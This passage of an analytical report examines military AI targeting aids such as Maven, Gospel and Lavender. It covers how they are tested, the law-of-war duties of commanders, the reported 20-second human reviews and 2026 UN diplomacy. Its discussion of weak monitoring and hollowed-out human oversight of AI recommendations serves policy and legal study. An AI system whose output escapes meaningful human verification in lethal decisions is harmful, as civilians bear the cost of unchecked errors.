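Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. In February 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the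 first half of 2019 alone. The military has since confirmed five deaths in all. Capital FM (2025) reports that by 2025 the command had stopped giving casualty estimates in its statements, though its commander, General Michael Langley, said it remained "very transparent" and investigated every allegation thoroughly.

This disagreement is also a problem for testing. If engineers had used the command's 2020 figures to monitor Maven, they would have found a single strike that harmed civilians and concluded that nothing was wrong, whereas Airwars' figures would have shown them dozens. Monitoring in the field depends on an accurate count of what went wrong, and here the organisation that carried out the strikes kept the official count.

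### What "20 people for 2,000" measures

Supporters of Maven usually answer such doubts by citing its efficiency, especially the exercises in which about 20 people did the work of more than 2,000. That figure measures staffing, not how many targets were wrong. An exercise can hardly measure wrong targets, because the enemy is imaginary and no civilians live near the targets.

The gain in staff is surely real, because so much of the old work consisted of moving data between terminals. But it needn't mean that people now have more time to think. If Drew Cukor's estimate that analysts spent only 3% of their time on analysis was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working at it full time. Twenty people whom software has relieved of all the gathering would do a third as much for the same number of targets. (Cukor was describing analysts in general, so this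 is only a rough check, and good software should also make each hour of analysis worth more.)

A fairer test would give similar teams, some using Maven and some not, the same set of proposed targets, with schools and decoys planted among them. It would count the wrong targets each team approved as well as the hours it spent.

### Field it first, or test it first?

The case for fielding quickly is strongest when the enemy is changing too. A tool that spends two years in testing may meet an opponent who no longer behaves as the test assumed. Users also find faults that testers miss, such as the DASH plans that ignored cloud. Slow approval can even keep people in danger, because it delays repairs as well as new features. If each change made after Minab had needed a year of review, officers would still be using the version from February. DOT&E has moved some way towards this view, and wants to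 merge the separate rounds of testing by contractors, engineers and operational testers and to draw on data from a system's early use.

The case for independent testing is that it finds problems in systems whose makers presumably thought them ready. In the 2025 financial year DOT&E judged four of 11 systems effective in operations, four partly effective and three not effective. Over the nine years before, 53% of 167 systems passed. Few of these systems were AI advisers. An outside verdict also gives the user some leverage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes the former Pentagon acquisition chief William LaPlante, who doubts that the Air Force's own test centre would have the clout to get faults fixed. He argues that DOT&E's annual report had that clout because the press and Congress read it.

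Testing in use works well when mistakes are found quickly and do little harm. If a logistics tool sends the wrong spare part, a mechanic will complain within days. Testing in use can also work for weapons, where the result is physical. A programme under DOT&E maintains the software that predicts what a bomb will do to a target and its surroundings, and collects records of real strikes to check those predictions. In 2025 it also detonated a munition buried beneath a two-storey structure to measure the effect on people and buildings nearby. After a strike, armed forces can measure the damage to a building, but they often can't establish who was inside or whether those people were fighters.

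Armed forces could therefore release most updates to maps, supply and readiness tools immediately, with a way to undo them, and hold back anything that nominates or ranks targets until someone outside the programme has tested it. A computer can test a tool on a hidden set of pictures overnight, and only a major change, such as a new language model, would need weeks of trials with users. But someone has to be responsible for the hidden set, keep it current and have the authority to stop a release. DOT&E has 30 civilian posts for 173 programmes, so the work would probably fall to the services' own test agencies.

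## What must a commander check before acting on a recommendation?

A test agency's approval of a targeting tool does not make any particular strike lawful. The law of war puts the duty to check on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whether the proposal came from a sergeant, an informer or a program.

### The rules and who must follow them

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Five of its duties matter to an officer considering a recommended target.

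| Duty | Article | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military |
| Presume civilian status | 50(1), 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and a school, home or place of worship as not in military use |
| Reduce harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics |
| Weigh | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
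| Cancel | 57(2)(b) | Stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive |

More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, including Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. For these three, any such duty has to come from customary law, the rules that bind every state because states generally follow them and regard them as law. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that all the duties in the table are customary except the presumption of civilian status. The United States and Israel accept most of this but dispute some details.

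The study concluded only that, when there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assess carefully whether there is enough evidence to justify an attack. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual denied that the presumption was customary law until it was revised in 2023. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

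None of these rules sets a percentage for how certain a commander must be. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, judging a general who had besieged Sarajevo, held that a person may attack an object only if it is reasonable to believe, on the information they have, that it serves a military use. A confidence score of 90% can't by itself make that belief reasonable, because reasonableness also depends on where the score came from and what else the commander could have checked.

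Software is even less useful for judging whether harm would be excessive. It can estimate how many people are inside the blast radius, but four expected deaths might be lawful in an attack on a large ammunition store and plainly unlawful in an attack on a single sentry post. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. If a smaller bomb or a later strike would spare two of the four people, the commander should normally choose that option before asking whether the remaining two deaths would be excessive.

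### What "feasible" means when the machine is fast

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has ratified, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Britain interprets "feasible" in Additional Protocol I the same way.

In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor applied the duty to NATO's bombing campaign. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, though they have some discretion over which means to use. The committee thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because another agency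 had given them false information. The United States still paid China compensation. A commander who relied on Maven could try the same defence, but it would be much weaker if the software had flagged the record as old, as it reportedly did before Minab.

Fast software should leave more time for checking. If a target will stay within reach for 20 minutes and people need 16 to plan the strike, they have four left to check it, but they have nearly 20 if software plans it in eight seconds. Software can also make new checks practical. Comparing this week's satellite picture with one from ten years ago once required an analyst, and a force that can now do it in seconds will struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible.

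But a headquarters can use the same 20 minutes to work on five targets, which brings the time for each back to four minutes. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call this induced scarcity of time, because commanders create it by making people keep up with the machine. They contrast it with inherent scarcity, which comes from the situation, for example from a missile's flight time.

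Additional Protocol I does not specify whether commanders may cite a shortage of time they created themselves as a reason for checking less. They can point to the words "military considerations", since hitting many targets at once can preserve surprise and a slower pace may not be possible against an enemy with similar software. Those arguments have force, but they concern particular targets. A commander should therefore be able to say what the force would lose by delaying this strike for as long as the check takes, not just how many other targets were waiting.

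### A building and a missile

In an invented example, software recommends bombing a two-storey building at 14:20. A database lists the building as a signals post, but the newest picture of it is 18 months old, and a satellite will pass over in six hours. Nothing suggests that the signallers are about to leave. The software chose 14:20 because an aircraft would be free then, so waiting would require little more than a change to the flying schedule. A commander who attacks without the new picture has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

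Suppose the picture shows aerials on the roof and washing on the balconies. The aerials support the database entry, but the washing suggests that families live there. The commander has to look for a weapon or a time of attack that would spare them, and then weigh whatever harm remains. The duty to cancel continues after the aircraft takes off, so someone has to keep watching the building, and headquarters has to be able to warn the pilot in time if, for example, a bus stops outside.

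The ship's crew in the earlier missile-defence example have 50 seconds before they have to fire. That is enough time to look at a second sensor, see whether the object is climbing, and check for a civilian transponder code, but not to telephone an airline. If everything still indicates a missile, firing is lawful even if the crew turn out to be wrong. Ignoring the transponder just because the software is usually right would be unlawful.

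Because the deadline is so short, the crew has to take most of the feasible precautions before the missile appears. They can load the airline timetables, mark the air routes and arrange a link to civilian radar. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, which covers this preparation. A navy that skipped it therefore can't rely entirely on the 50 seconds as an excuse.

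Amoroso and colleagues' example of inherent scarcity is the warning of a nuclear attack, when a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI hope it would detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to spend the extra minutes verifying the AI's output, since even a very accurate system may produce a rare false alarm and may not be able to explain its warning. But leaders already have to verify warnings from older sensors, so only any extra checking that AI warnings require counts against AI. The 30-minute deadline is also partly a matter of policy, because a country whose submarines would survive an attack doesn't have to decide before the missiles land.

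### Gospel, Lavender and the 20 seconds

The fullest public account of induced scarcity concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported on the AI systems Gospel, which proposes buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters. According to the reports, the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, a more than 700-fold increase. Amoroso and colleagues attribute this figure to anonymous sources, but a former Israeli chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had also stated it publicly.

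People still reviewed the targets. One source told the magazines that "it really is like a factory" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that with Lavender he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check could reveal that a suspect's phone now belonged to his wife, but not that a man had been mistaken for a fighter with the same name.

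The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since staff may break such a rule when they are in a hurry. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing his own habit, and nobody has published records showing how common it was.

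+972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Reviewing them all at the reported 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes 12,333 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working eight hours a day. A month matters in a war, but the names did not all need review at once. Whether a man belongs to an armed group seldom changes overnight, so analysts could have checked that before anyone knew where he was. Only his location and whether his family was with him had to be checked at the last moment. If these reports are accurate, Amoroso and colleagues are right that 20 seconds falls short of the legal duty to take precautions.

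Their other argument is weaker. The magazines reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it had no right to attack, in breach of the rules. But any large campaign is virtually certain to include some mistakes. With an error rate of only 1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 strikes without one is about one in 23,000. The law tolerates honest errors that remain after every feasible check. What makes the 10% so damaging, if it is true, is that commanders reportedly knew about it and did not order the longer check that might have reduced it. (The figure also describes the names Lavender marked, not the strikes that followed.)

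A war crime is harder to prove than a breach of the duty to verify. A state can be responsible because its officers checked too little, but convicting someone of the crime of attacking civilians generally requires proof of intent or knowledge.

### Does better software make attacks more lawful?

In 2022 Andrew Ilachinski and Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, proposed AI tools to reduce civilian harm. The tools would warn of people walking into the target area, recognise protective symbols such as a red cross, and detect changes since the last estimate of civilian harm. This would support the duties to verify and to cancel. But a force has to buy and use the tools for that purpose, and a program that finds targets well may still miss reasons to hold fire.

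The ICRC accepts that faster and wider analysis could help commanders protect civilians, but wants limits on how far they rely on it. It says people should make the legal judgements themselves and compare a tool's output with other sources. This is sensible advice, but the comparison helps little when the other sources draw on the same database as the tool.

Human approval may also come too late. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that these tools merely assist. The American targeting cycle has six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage, and officers develop and rank targets in the second. If software identifies, selects and nominates targets in that phase, it has shaped the choice long before anyone approves a strike. Dorsey and Bo's case study is the reported Israeli practice,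 so the doubts about that reporting also apply to their study. Their point about timing holds even if the reporting is wrong, and it suggests that verification should begin when a name or a building enters the target list.

The Israeli legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany raise a problem that would remain even if every recommendation were valid. Armies used to run out of known targets, which limited destruction even when the law would have allowed more. Software that keeps finding lawful targets can remove that limit. Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and the military advantage is enough to justify that death. Fifty strikes would be expected to kill 50 civilians and 1,000 strikes to kill 1,000, and all of them could be lawful, because the rule on excessive harm applies to each attack and not to the war as a whole. Destroying more of the enemy's forces might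 end the war sooner and save lives, but that is a prediction about the whole war, which an officer approving a single target cannot check.

### Do legal reviews reach decision support?

Articles 50 to 57 cover attacks by any means, so they apply fully to a strike that software recommended. It is less clear how Article 36 applies. It requires states to review the legality of each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they develop or acquire, but a map that ranks targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a state could decide that it needs no review. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher, has argued that such software does need review when it shapes decisions in an attack. That is the better reading for a tool like Maven, which changes how an armed force selects its targets and so arguably changes its method of warfare.

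A legal review might still achieve little, because it mainly determines whether international law would prohibit using a tool in some or all circumstances, and someone who checks the targets properly can always use a target-ranking tool lawfully. A useful review would set conditions, such as a maximum age for images or a minimum time per target, and lawyers would have to review the tool again after each major update. The treaty does not bind the United States, which reviews new weapons under its own policy.

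### Where the diplomacy stood in late 2026

Diplomats have focused mostly on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called in August for a binding instrument on these weapons. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

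The draft dealt more directly with decision support than the final text did. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for human review before attacks on military targets selected by AI. It summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. In November a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026). These talks work by consensus, so one country can block any result.

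Separate UN talks cover military AI more broadly. At the first meeting, in June 2026, participants discussed Maven and tools that recommend courses of action, and many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Participants proposed measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but agreed on none. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) found that most states at the meeting wanted a new UN process open to every country.

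*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on 30 October, with 171 states in favour, that provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. This would be a modest step, because a dialogue creates no duties for anyone.

Voluntary agreements outside the UN have also lost support. Only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations of a summit in Spain in February (Ermert, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), and the United States has suspended work on the political declaration it once led, according to Just Security.

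The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. Its head, Robin Geiss, argues in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon attacks, which software companies usually don't do, but their designers may decide whether an officer sees the date of the latest image before pressing "approve".
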